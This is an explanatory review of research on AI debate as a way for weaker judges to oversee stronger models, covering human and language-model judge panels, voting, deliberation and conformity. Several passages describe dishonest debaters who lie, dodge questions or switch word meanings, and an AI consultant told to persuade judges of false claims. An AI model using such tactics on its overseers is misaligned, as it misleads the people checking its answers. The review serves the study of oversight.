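In the debate that went wrong, the lay judge misunderstood the question, which was whether the problem classes P and BPP are probably equal. P contains problems that a computer can solve quickly, and BPP contains problems it can solve quickly if it may toss coins and occasionally make a mistake. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* explains that the debaters minimized contact with the judge to avoid "tells", such as a tone of voice that gives the liar away.

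The other debate was about how fast a quantum computer can solve boolean satisfiability, the task of deciding whether any setting of a circuit's inputs makes its output true. Red, the liar, claimed that a known algorithm solves it quickly. Blue said that the time needed almost certainly grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The judge began by asking what most of the words in the question meant, and later offered the intuition that if only one setting works, it should be extremely hard to find. The debaters then argued about this intuition. Red replied that everyday intuitions fail in quantum physics. Blue answered that this one was sound and told the judge what to ask Red next.

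The debate ended on a point that a layperson could check. In quantum mechanics, each state has a number called an amplitude. The squares of the amplitudes are probabilities, so they must add up to 1. Red's algorithm took an amount from one amplitude and added the same amount to another. Suppose the amplitudes are 0.6 and 0.8, whose squares add to 1. Moving 0.1 from the larger to the smaller makes both 0.7, and the squares then add to 0.98. Blue could cite one sentence from Wikipedia and used it to establish the rule about probabilities.

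The organisers showed the finished transcript to several other people, and all of them identified the liar. These readers could not ask anything, but they could read the first judge's questions and the replies, so they may have benefited from questions they had not thought to ask.

That assumption is quite uncertain, because Red's lie may have been easier to expose than the lie in the debate about P and BPP. Some readers may have doubted Red from the start because they had heard that quantum computers are not good at everything. The organisers asked readers how confident they were before reading, but the article does not include their answers. Five people guessing at random would all be right about once in 32 tries. Irving and Askell present the transcript as an illustration, not as data.

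Questions can also help for reasons that would not apply to AI debaters. OpenAI built a game in which two people argue about whether a hidden image shows a cat or a dog. The judge sees only the one pixel that each debater may reveal at the end. Honest players usually won, but a judge could ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the image as possible, because people struggle to invent details that fast. An AI system might not have this difficulty.

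### Questions that a debater can dodge

OpenAI continued this work with a larger team. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the team's research in the second half of 2019. The team had planned to show short debates to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, but found that the workers rushed. It switched to better judges who could ask questions and interact with the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on each.

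Most of the questions came from a physics puzzle book. One was about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a question in return. Dishonest debaters also ignored questions or complained that they were too vague to answer. Judges found it hard to keep track of which questions and objections the debaters had dealt with, and a right to ask questions is of little use if nobody notices when they go unanswered.

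To stop debaters from evading challenges, the team made each round focus on one disputed claim from the round before. A dishonest debater could still evade them by using a word in two senses. For example, the debater might argue that an iceberg's "displacement" increases when its air escapes, and that the water therefore spills over. The first step is true only if "displacement" refers to the ice alone, but the second follows only if it refers to the ice and the air together. The dishonest debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step was under attack, and the honest debater had only 250 characters to explain this.

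Barnes and colleagues proposed cross-examination as a remedy. A debater can question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, before the opponent knew which answer would be convenient. If the copy says that "displacement" covers only the ice, the honest debater attacks the second step. If copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. People cannot copy themselves, so the team suggested replaying the debate from the earlier point. It also suggested having a teammate leave the room and answer later with only the earlier notes, but had not tried this.

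In cross-examination, the debaters ask the questions instead of the judge. It happens outside the main debate, and the judge sees only the exchanges that a debater chooses to quote. This saves the judge's time and may suit a weaker judge, since contradictory answers are easier to recognise than a bad argument about physics. But it would not have helped the lay judge who misunderstood the question about P and BPP, because only that judge could have revealed the misunderstanding.

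The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They described cross-examination as promising in several examples but gave no accuracy figures and did not compare judges. Questions of any kind also fail when neither debater can find the flaw in an argument. In one trial, Elizabeth Barnes played both sides of a debate about water squirting from pipes. She was fairly sure that the dishonest argument was wrong, but as the honest debater she could not say where.

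### Hundreds of people and ten technical topics

Larger trials with people gave mixed results. Carro and colleagues note that short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions in two 2022 studies by Parrish and colleagues. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see.

For their own study, Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants, and kept 507 responses. (The group sizes in their results add up to 493.) The topics were ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Each participant went through these steps:

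1. They chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. This sorted them into those who began with a true general belief and those who began with a false one.
2. They chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One pair concerned US policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government had banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it had paid for research and then given up on the idea.
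3. They read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, argued for the specific statements over three rounds.
4. They chose again and gave a new confidence rating.

Among the 92 people who judged alone, the share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people switched to the true statement and four switched away from it. The change remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran (p = 0.028).

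Another 80 people took part in consultancy instead. Their accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73. This matters for uptake because only the consultancy judges could ask questions, while the debate judges read finished transcripts. The AI consultant was instructed to address the judge's questions and also to persuade the judge of the statement it had been given, true or false. Its answers, with no opponent to contradict them, seem to have made people more confident without making them more accurate. The study did not test a debate in which judges could ask questions, so it cannot show what questions would have added there.

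The gain from debate may be smaller than the headline figure. Two other groups did the same thing as the people who judged alone, reading a debate and giving a verdict, before they discussed it with others.

| What participants did after the debate | People | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Switched to the true statement | Switched to the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
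| Nothing further | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Talked with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Talked with two language models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| All three groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 | 25 |

The group with the largest gain also started lowest, which may be partly luck. Across all three groups, the gain is about ten percentage points instead of sixteen. This smaller gain is still unlikely to be due to chance. If people were equally likely to switch in either direction, a split as uneven as 58 to 25 would occur in fewer than one in a thousand studies.

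A fourth group of 89 people read a debate about one claim and were then asked about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same rate as people who were asked about the claim they had read about. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit of reading a debate carries over to related claims. However, the result was not significantly better than guessing, and the true difference between the two groups could be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction.

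### What voting added

The researchers simulated voting panels using verdicts from 216 people who had already judged debates. They sorted these judges into 72 groups of three who had all read the same debate, then worked out what each group would have decided. The judges never met and did not know that anyone would combine their verdicts.

Under simple majority voting, the groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. With each vote weighted by the judge's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Both gains were significant and larger than the gain for single judges.

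Accuracy rose by 19 points for the groups, against 13 points for the 216 individuals in them. Part of the groups' gain is the effect that Condorcet's theorem predicts. The 324 people from whom the groups came were right 48.5% of the time before the debate and 58.6% afterwards. For three independent judges who vote, the theorem's formula gives 47.7% and 62.8%. Voting therefore lowers accuracy before the debate and raises it afterwards, which makes the gain look larger. For an organiser, the relevant comparison is between one judge and three after the same debate, where voting seems to add about four points.

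The table shows how many groups were right, split by whether most of their members started with a true or a false general belief.

| Rule and stage | True-belief majority (36 groups) | False-belief majority (36 groups) | All 72 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, before the debate | 24 | 7 | 31 |
| Simple majority, after the debate | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Confidence weights, before the debate | 26 | 7 | 33 |
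| Confidence weights, after the debate | 31 | 16 | 47 |

With confidence weights, two more of the 72 groups were right at the end, which is too small a difference to favor either rule. The members' initial beliefs mattered far more. Under either rule, groups in which most members started with a true belief were right after the debate twice as often as the other groups.

If a vote's weight is the judge's confidence score, one judge can outvote two others only by being more confident than both combined, which explains why the two rules nearly always agreed. The average score after the debate was 67.5, so two average judges have a combined weight of 135, and nobody can score above 100. The rules give different results only when both members of the majority are quite unsure. With scores of 90, 45 and 40, for example, the confident judge can outvote the other two. The two cautious judges then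 lose a vote they would have won under simple majority, which is fair to them only if their doubts were a good guide to their accuracy.

### Talking after the debate

The 127 people who talked with other judges did so in small online group chats. A coordinator opened each discussion, posted neutral prompts to encourage everyone to take part, and closed it after three to ten minutes. Each person then gave their own final verdict. They did not have to agree, and the researchers did not combine the verdicts into a group decision.

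Accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%. Only 13 people changed their minds, six towards the true statement and seven away from it, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. An organiser who weighted votes by the confidence judges report after a discussion could be rewarding confidence that the discussion had inflated.

The chat let judges answer each other, but the study does not report whether they did or whether good points were ignored. The discussions were short, and because the judges had all read the same transcript, they may have had little new to tell each other. The visa specialist imagined earlier could have told fellow judges something they did not know, but Carro and colleagues chose topics on which their judges had no expertise.

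In the remaining group, each person talked with two language models, one arguing for each statement. Nine people switched to the true statement and six switched away from it. This raised accuracy from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change well within the range of chance. In panels made up entirely of language models, discussion changed verdicts more often and sometimes made them worse.

### Confident judges and accurate judges

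Judges' confidence partly predicted whether they were right. Using data from people who judged alone and people who deliberated, Carro and colleagues checked how discarding verdicts from less confident judges would affect accuracy. Without a filter, 61.3% of verdicts were right. Among verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85, 75.0% were right, but these made up only 27.6% of the total, so an organiser who applied this filter would exclude nearly three in four judges from each decision.

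The figures compare verdicts, and each person judged only one debate, so they do not show that confident people are better judges. High confidence might come from someone who is usually right, someone who happened to know the topic, or someone who is sure about everything. Among those who judged alone, people who began with a false belief were slightly more confident after the debate than people who began with a true one (70 versus 66), although they were right less often (44% versus 70%). In the larger set of people used for the voting groups, those who began with a true belief were more confident.

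Judges who were less confident before the debate seemed to learn more from it. Their accuracy rose by about four percentage points more than that of confident judges at every cutoff the researchers used to separate the two groups, but none of these differences was statistically significant. If the effect is real, it suggests that organisers should not exclude people for being unsure beforehand, since debate may help them most.

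### Judges with mistaken beliefs

People who began with a false general belief also gained more from the debate. Among people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% for those who began with a false belief and from 62% to 70% for the others. Neither change was significant by itself, and people who start lower have more room to improve. In every condition, the accuracy of people who began with a false belief was still below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, after the debate.

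The log-odds rule would give a slightly negative weight to judges who are right 44% of the time, but no organiser could apply this to a real debate. The organiser would have to know the truth about the topic to identify which judges hold a false belief, and would then not need judges.

A person can also be mistaken about one topic without having weak judgement. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never worked may know a good deal about fusion. The general beliefs did not predict the specific ones very well. Before the debate or consultancy, the two matched in about 67% of cases, compared with 50% by guessing.

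The label "false" also depends on the researchers' answer key. They wrote the statements themselves, and no specialist checked them. For one topic, they count as true the statement that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs. A participant who takes "organ" to mean a working heart or kidney could reasonably choose the other statement and be marked wrong. An organiser who tested judges on such a question might give less weight to better-informed judges.

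Rahman and colleagues studied stronger beliefs in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). They used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and divided their judges into people with mainstream beliefs and sceptics. Carro and colleagues, who partly modelled their study on this one, report that their human judges gained more from debate than Rahman's did, but started from lower accuracy. Familiarity may explain some of the difference, since everyone lived through the pandemic, and research finds that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's beliefs, depends on how well a person knows the topic. The studies also differed in other ways. For example, Carro and colleagues gave each person only one debate, so that earlier debates could not influence their judgement.

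A committed sceptic may also have less effect on what debaters learn to say than an undecided judge with the same vote. Carro and colleagues could not observe this because their debaters did not know the judges' beliefs or learn from the verdicts.

### Whose verdict mattered

The appendices to the study by Carro and colleagues break down the human judges' accuracy, confidence and changes of mind by starting belief and stage. They do not report how often one person's verdict decided the result of a voting group, or whether the people who changed their minds in a chat had been outnumbered. The researchers examined this only for language models.

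Average accuracy is not enough to work out how often a single judge's vote decided the result. The 45 groups that were right under simple majority might all have been unanimous, so that no single judge could have changed the result, or they might all have split two to one, so that either judge in the majority could have reversed it. If three judges are each right 58.6% of the time and err independently, each has the deciding vote in about 49% of debates. The actual figure could be quite different, because judges who read the same transcript may make the same mistakes. The researchers have published their data, so anyone could count how the groups split.

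The data could not show whether weaker judges had less influence than stronger ones, because ability has to be measured over many debates and no participant judged more than one. The sample may also have left out some of the weakest judges, since the researchers accepted only people with a 95% approval rate on Prolific and removed those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly.

Measuring a judge's ability takes many debates. Suppose one judge is right 75% of the time and another 60%. If each judges ten debates, the weaker one will score at least as well as the stronger about three times in ten. With fifty debates each, this still happens about one time in fifteen.

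## Experiments with panels of language-model judges

Researchers can have language models judge thousands of debates, and can give the same debate to two panels that differ in a single judge. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from models and used some of them to tally which judges gave way when a panel disagreed.

### Panels that differ by one judge

The panels read debates from the same set as the human judges. Most panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model than the debaters. Without special instructions, Sonnet 4 chose the true statement about 85% of the time before reading a debate, so most panels would have agreed from the start. To create disagreement, the researchers wrote either the true or the false general belief about the topic into each judge's prompt. These judges picked the specific statement that fitted their assigned belief 87%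 of the time.

Each panel had three or seven judges, split 2–1 or 4–3 between the two beliefs. Every debate went to two panels that differed only in one judge's belief, so that most judges held the true belief in one panel and the false belief in the other. Panels of identical models therefore had an overall accuracy near 50% before the judges read a debate. That figure reflects the design, so the changes from one stage to the next are more informative.

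After reading the debate, each judge gave a verdict and a confidence score. The researchers tried four ways of reaching a result:

- **Voting:** a simple majority decides.
- **Weighted voting:** each vote counts in proportion to an adjusted version of the judge's confidence score.
- **Free deliberation:** the judges share their main points, reply to each other and then each give a final verdict.
- **Forced consensus:** the judges have the same exchange but must agree on one verdict.

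Under free deliberation, accuracy means the share of individual judges who were right at the end. Under the other three rules, it means the share of panels that were right.

### Who gives way

In three-judge panels of identical models, 25.1% of minority judges switched during free deliberation, compared with 8.2% of majority judges. Requiring consensus widened the gap, with 53.8% of minority judges and 5.1% of majority judges switching. Both differences were significant (p < 0.001) after correction for multiple tests.

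Every judge on these panels was the same model, so the minority judges were no weaker than the others. They switched more often because they were in the minority, but they were not necessarily deferring to the majority. On a panel of three, a lone dissenter reads two arguments from its colleagues, both against its verdict, while each of the other judges reads one for and one against. Even a judge that weighed every argument fairly would therefore switch more often when it was the lone dissenter.

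In the three-judge panels, minority judges who were right switched answers more often (25.8%) than those who were wrong (17.7%), even though they had been slightly more confident before the discussion (81.5 against 78.7 out of 100). If the judges were responding to good reasons, those who were right should have switched less often.

This gap could easily be due to chance. On a slightly different count of the same panels (29.3% against 21.1%), the test gives p = 0.14 before correction and 0.55 after. Being right gave a minority judge no visible protection, but the evidence does not show that it was a disadvantage. Carro and colleagues suggest that the false arguments may have been more persuasive, or that judges may have held false beliefs more firmly than true ones. The prompts may also have made the results harder to interpret, because they told judges to answer from their assigned perspective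 but to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons.

When a lone dissenter switches to the other two judges' verdict, the panel's verdict stays the same, but a 2–1 split becomes 3–0. If organisers train a judge model on the final verdicts, the training data will show no disagreement. They can avoid this by also storing the verdicts that judges gave before they talked.

### What forced consensus costs

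Forced consensus lowered the panels' accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). Nearly all of the drop was in panels where most judges held the true belief. Their accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%, because 20 of the 188 panels lost a correct verdict and none gained one. The accuracy of panels with a mistaken majority barely changed, from 7.6% to 8.1%.

Some of this loss may come from the scoring. The researchers counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree, which happened in 4.1% of cases, or about 16 of the 386 panels. Of the 24 panels that lost a correct majority verdict, up to two thirds may therefore have ended in deadlock, while at least eight agreed on the false statement. For an organiser who treats a deadlock as "we do not know yet", the headline figure overstates how many correct verdicts are lost to outright error.

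Simple voting ended at 53.8%, almost ten points above forced consensus (p < 0.001). However, the voting panels were already about five points ahead before the consensus panels began to deliberate, because the researchers ran each method separately and the judges' verdicts varied between runs. Deliberation can therefore account for only about half of the final gap.

Free deliberation did less harm. In three-judge panels, the share of judges who were right went from 50.5% to 50.0%, a difference well within chance. It rose slightly in panels with a true-belief majority, from 66.8% to 68.7%, and fell slightly in the others, from 34.2% to 31.3%. Giving way to the majority helps when the majority is right, and the researchers had made it wrong in half the panels.

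### When confidence carries more weight than numbers

Weighted voting gave minorities more influence, especially on seven-judge panels. The table shows how often these panels were right after the debate.

| Rule | Most judges have the true belief | Most judges have the false belief | All panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 91.9% | 20.7% | 56.3% |
| Confidence weights | 81.3% | 42.9% | 62.1% |

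When votes are weighted by confidence, three confident judges can outweigh four hesitant ones. This produced the correct answer in many panels with a mistaken majority, but it also let mistaken minorities win more often. The net gain depends on how common mistaken majorities are, and in this experiment half the panels had one. If only one in five did, the same figures would put simple majority at 77.7% and confidence weighting at 73.6%. Carro and colleagues compared the two rules in three-judge panels, and weighted voting scored 1.5 points higher (p = 0.15).

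The judges' confidence was a poor guide to whether their verdicts were correct. Judges were about 10 points more confident when their verdict matched the belief in their prompt, but only 3.5 points more confident when it was correct. After deliberation among identical judges, correct verdicts were no more likely than incorrect ones to have the higher confidence score, so scores collected at that stage would not have been useful for weighting the votes.

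### Mixed panels

For some panels, the researchers drew judges at random from five models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also gave each judge a persona with five attributes, such as a religion and a political affiliation. In these mixed panels, minority judges who were wrong yielded to the majority more often than those who were right.

| Panel | Judges right after the debate | Judges right after free deliberation | p for the change | Right minority judges who switched | Wrong minority judges who switched |
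|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three identical models | 50.5% | 50.0% | 1.0 | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven identical models | 50.9% | 48.1% | 0.13 | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed models | 59.5% | 63.1% | 0.10 | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed models | 58.3% | 64.3% | 0.006 | 11.1% | 27.8% |

With seven judges, the reversal in who gave way is significant (p < 0.001), and so is the 8.9-point difference between mixed and identical panels in how much deliberation helped (p < 0.001). With three judges, both effects are in the same direction as with seven but are not significant (p = 0.21 and p = 0.14).

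These results do not show that variety itself caused the improvement. The researchers changed the models and the personas together, so either could be responsible. The added models may also have been less willing to follow a false prompt. In seven-judge panels where four judges received the false belief, 43% of judges would have chosen the true statement if all had followed their prompts. Before the debate, 45% of judges on identical panels chose it, compared with 57% on mixed panels. The true statement therefore often had more supporters than the design intended, and judges who simply joined the larger side would often have moved towards it.

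Carro and colleagues did not test voting with mixed panels, so it is unclear whether such a panel needs discussion or whether counting its first verdicts would work as well. Work on groups of models that solve problems together gives some reason to doubt that discussion is needed. According to *Minority Sentinel* (2026), Choi and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between models that discussed a question and models that answered independently, once both groups combined their answers in the same way. The hard part was identifying the correct answer when the models disagreed.

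### Seven judges instead of three

Going from three judges to seven did not significantly change final accuracy under any rule that Carro and colleagues tried at both sizes (p ≥ 0.24 for each). In Condorcet's theorem, larger groups do better because they are less likely to have a mistaken majority. The researchers removed that advantage by giving half the panels a mistaken majority at both sizes, so their result does not contradict the theorem. They also made the minority a larger share of the seven-judge panels (43%) than of the three-judge panels (33%).

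The experiment shows that extra copies of a model seldom overturn a panel's mistaken majority, either by voting or by arguing. It also concentrates on the closest cases. Shu's panel of seven models split 4–3 on only about a sixth of its cases, so a panel that forms its own opinions may face such splits much less often than the experiment's panels did.

### Why copies add so little

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how often model judges make the same mistakes. They built juries by asking one model several times which of two responses was better, with some randomness in its answers, and taking the majority verdict. One of the test sets, LLMBar, has 419 pairs designed to mislead judges.

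The researchers expressed the overlap in errors as a correlation ρ. A value of 0 means one juror's mistake makes another's no more likely, and a value of 1 means the jurors are always all right or all wrong. On LLMBar, the correlation ranged from 0.944 to 0.972 for juries of Qwen3 models and from 0.664 to 0.706 for juries of MiniMax models.

With correlations that high, adding jurors hardly changes accuracy. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time alone, 47.5% as a jury of three and 48.2% as a jury of five. Condorcet's formula predicts that independent judges this weak would do worse in a group, falling to about 43% with five. The copies avoided that loss because they nearly always voted the same way. Copies of a more accurate model would miss the usual gain from voting for the same reason.

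Yang and colleagues could predict jury accuracy closely by allowing for the correlation. In their model, each question has its own probability q that a juror answers it correctly. Across questions, q follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters

α = p·s and β = (1 − p)·s, where s = 1/ρ − 1

and p is the judge's average accuracy. When ρ is near 1, most questions have a q close to 0 or 1, so a question that fools one juror fools nearly all of them. The table applies this model to an invented judge who is right 70% of the time.

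| Error correlation | One judge | Three judges | Five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 0.7 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 70.6% |
| 0.95 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

At a correlation of 0.7, no number of jurors would raise accuracy above 71%. On the two test sets for which the researchers report the comparison, predictions of the real jury's accuracy were typically off by 8 to 9 percentage points when they assumed independence and by less than one point when they included the correlation.

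Juries of different models also did worse than independent judges would have. The jurors all still read the same responses under the same instructions, and a misleading response can fool models from several companies.

The correlation affects influence as well as accuracy. If seven judges have equal votes but an organiser fills five of the seats with copies of one model, the copies will nearly always agree and outvote the other two judges. Those two will almost never change a result, even if they are more accurate than the copies.

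### Disagreement without an answer key

Judges who often disagree do not necessarily make a good jury. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) used six model judges, two copies each of three models, to decide 60 debates about public policy. The jury was unanimous in only 23 debates (38.3%). One judge dissented in 11 debates, two dissented in 19, and the jury split evenly in the remaining seven. The side whose supporters reported more total confidence won, so confidence scores alone decided the evenly split debates.

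The side opposing the motion won 71.7% of the debates, although the researchers had tried to give both sides a fair chance. They could not explain the imbalance, and the same judge could reach different verdicts on identical debates. Without reliable correct answers, they could not tell whether dissenting judges had noticed something the others had missed. They decided not to base their main findings on the jury.

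One motion, about limiting how much of a social media company any one person may control, divided the jury in 80% of its debates. Judges who weigh property rights and concentrated power differently could disagree on that motion without any of them being wrong. Judges can also disagree because their answers vary randomly. An organiser can measure this variation by giving each judge the same debate twice.

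### Stronger and weaker models in one group

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave teams of models logic puzzles about knights (who always tell the truth), knaves (who always lie) and spies (who may do either). A typical team had a strong, a medium and a weak model, ranked by how well each did alone on 100 puzzles. Each model first assigned every character a role. The team then discussed the characters one at a time, each model could revise its answer, and a majority vote settled each role.

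When most of the team was wrong, two stronger models corrected themselves in 34.4% and 30.0% of cases, but a weaker one did so in only 3.6%. Poorer reasoning contributes to this gap, because a model has to find the right answer before it can defend it against a majority, and weaker models find it less often. The figures therefore don't show how much more, if at all, the weaker model defers to the majority.

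The reasoning ability and diversity of a team's members mattered most to its success. Letting models see each other's confidence scores made little difference. Discussion helped most when models changed their answers in response to valid arguments, which is a reason to consider whether judges act on each other's valid arguments as well as how they vote.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) more clearly separates giving way to peers from reasoning, because it varies how many of a model's seven peers agree with it. The table shows how often models went along with the wrong answer, by model size, which is only a rough guide to ability. Size is measured in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

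| Model size | No allies | One ally | Two allies | Three allies | Four allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 4 billion) | 27.8% | 29.2% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 3.5% |
| Medium (7 to 14 billion) | 10.4% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| Large (27 billion or more) | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

When no other model agreed with them, small models abandoned correct answers about four times as often as large models did. Having one ally did not help them, and they kept their answers reliably only when the wrong answer no longer had a majority. A small model that is right may therefore have little effect on a discussion because it stops defending its answer before the others have considered it.

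Yang and colleagues also paired weak judges with strong ones and let them argue for up to three rounds. On LLMBar, the second-smallest Qwen3 model was right 61.7% of the time when it judged alone, and GLM-5.1 was right 90.0% of the time. Together they were right 89.7% of the time. They would score about the same if the weaker judge simply adopted the stronger one's verdict, in which case the organiser could have used GLM-5.1 alone. Some of the apparent improvement may have come from correcting misread verdicts, because the researchers' software recorded a vote for the first response whenever it could not read a judge's opening verdict. They did not log how often this happened.

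*Silent Dissent* (Ni, 2026) examined the internal activity of models that had yielded to a unanimous majority. After giving in, all four models tested sometimes still represented the premise behind their original answer. In those cases they also represented the premise behind their peers' answer, so the finding does not show that they secretly disagreed. Strengthening the representation of the original premise restored the original answer in only two of the four models.

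Ni also found that hiding a model's earlier answer from it could greatly change how often it gave way. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave way on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it could not. An organiser who lets model judges deliberate should therefore check whether each judge can see its first verdict.

### From model panels to human panels

Correlated errors limit panels of people in the same way as panels of models. Organisers can measure the correlation by having several people judge the same debates with known answers, as Yang and colleagues did with models. Seven people would probably differ from each other more than seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 would.

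The rates at which models gave way are much less likely to carry over to people. Carro and colleagues assigned the models' beliefs in a sentence or two of instructions, whereas people form theirs over years. Allies may also matter more to people. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own*, a single ally is enough to break a wrong majority's hold on a person. If so, an organiser could protect a human minority by seating like-minded judges in pairs, which did not help the smaller models.

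The case for keeping first verdicts separate from later discussion depends less on whether human panels behave like panels of language models. Organisers can record each person's verdict before the panel talks, let the panel report a split, and compare verdicts from before and after discussion on debates with known answers. These steps take little effort and would show whether people on a particular panel give way for good reasons.

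None of the panel experiments by Carro and colleagues shows how a group treats its weaker judges. The identical panels had no weaker judge, and for the mixed panels the researchers reported who switched by assigned belief and majority status, not by model. To separate the effect of weakness from that of being outnumbered, an experimenter could first measure each judge's accuracy, then place the same weak judge in the majority on some debates and in the minority on others. If the judge switched equally often in both positions, its ability would be the likelier cause. If it switched only when outnumbered, a stronger judge might do the same, which the experimenter could test by putting one in its place.

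## Experiments that vary the strength of a single judge

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* conjectures that debate helps strong judges but makes weak judges' verdicts worse. If so, weak judges could lose influence before anyone counts the votes, and organisers who design a debate around their best judges could leave the others with nothing useful to contribute.

### The threshold conjecture

Irving and Askell reason that a strong judge can follow arguments it could not have come up with itself, and can set a bias aside once a debater reveals it. A judge with a strong confirmation bias may accept misleading evidence and refuse to listen to explanations of what is wrong with it, so a debater's best strategy is to mislead that judge. Debate would then raise accuracy only for judges above some threshold of ability.

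They call this "only intuition" and do not know which side of the threshold most people are on. They also list ways the intuition could be wrong. The range of ability between clear success and clear failure could be very wide. The threshold could also vary so much between questions that even quite strong judges fall short on many of them.

The threshold may also depend on the format, such as how many times the debaters reply to each other. Suppose three judges are right 80%, 75% and 60% of the time when they answer alone. A long, technical format changes these figures to 90%, 82% and 55%, and a short one to 85%, 78% and 70%. If votes are weighted by each judge's log-odds of being right and the judges' errors are independent, the best judge decides every long debate alone, and the panel is right 90% of the time. In the short format, any two judges can outvote the third, and the panel is right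 88% of the time. An organiser who compares only the panel's accuracy will choose the long format, in which the two weaker judges' votes never affect the result.

No study has measured figures like these for people. The experiments below use language models as judges, and "weak" in their titles means weaker than the debaters. Most of them also compare judges of different strengths.

### Four judges, from weak to equal

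Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model, played both debaters. Three of the four judges (Gemma7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0) were weaker than the debaters, and the fourth was Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. The researchers took 128 questions from each of nine data sets.

For some questions, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. Debate helped every judge except Gemma7B, the weakest, which did no better than when it answered alone. These questions mostly test whether a judge can use new information. On text questions where everyone had the same information, the results were:

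- Gemma7B did better alone than with debate.
- GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = 0.037).
- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse with debate.

Gemma7B's result fits the conjecture, but Gemini Pro 1.5's does not, because it was the strongest judge and also lost accuracy. Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma7B was too weak to learn much from the debates, while Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging debaters no more capable than itself. On that reading, debate helps judges in a middle range of ability, and that range moves up as the debaters improve. The researchers also suspect that the judges' training had prepared them more for answering questions than for judging debates.

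A judge's starting accuracy alone does not reliably predict whether it will gain from a debate. Carro and colleagues tested two models as single judges without giving them prior beliefs, and both were weaker than the debaters on standard benchmarks. Both started at 85% accuracy, but after the debate GPT-5.2 rose to 90% (p = 0.044) and Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 79% (p = 0.068). Claude Sonnet 4's drop could be chance, but no threshold in starting accuracy would separate the two judges. The human judges in the same study started with much lower accuracy and also gained.

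### What a judge needs from a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers an explanation of who gains from debate. A proposer writes a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a critic says whether it agrees and why. Both then speak twice more, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. In all five pairings of debater and judge, the judge solved fewer problems than the debaters did. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution unopposed. They did not have the judge ask questions because a preliminary test had found no significant benefit.

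Each judge's score is its macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for the label "correct" and one for "incorrect". An F1 score combines how often the judge was right when it used a label with how many of the solutions that deserved the label received it. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that calls every solution correct scores badly.

Debate raised the score by 14.0 to 15.7 percentage points in three pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. One of the three gains shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's prompt. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

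A judge does not need to be able to solve a problem to benefit from a critique of someone else's solution. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself but gained 14 points from critiques, while the open model gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and gained almost nothing. The two solving rates are not directly comparable because the puzzles were harder.

The researchers propose two conditions for a gain. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. The three judges that gained did their own checking in at least 91% of the correct verdicts they gave after a full debate. For gpt-oss-20B, that share was 82% after consultancy but 31% after debate. For Qwen3-4B, the weakest judge, it fell from 67% after consultancy to 53% after debate. These judges tended to summarise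 the critic's objection instead of testing it. Neither condition was met in either pairing, so the experiment cannot show which one matters more.

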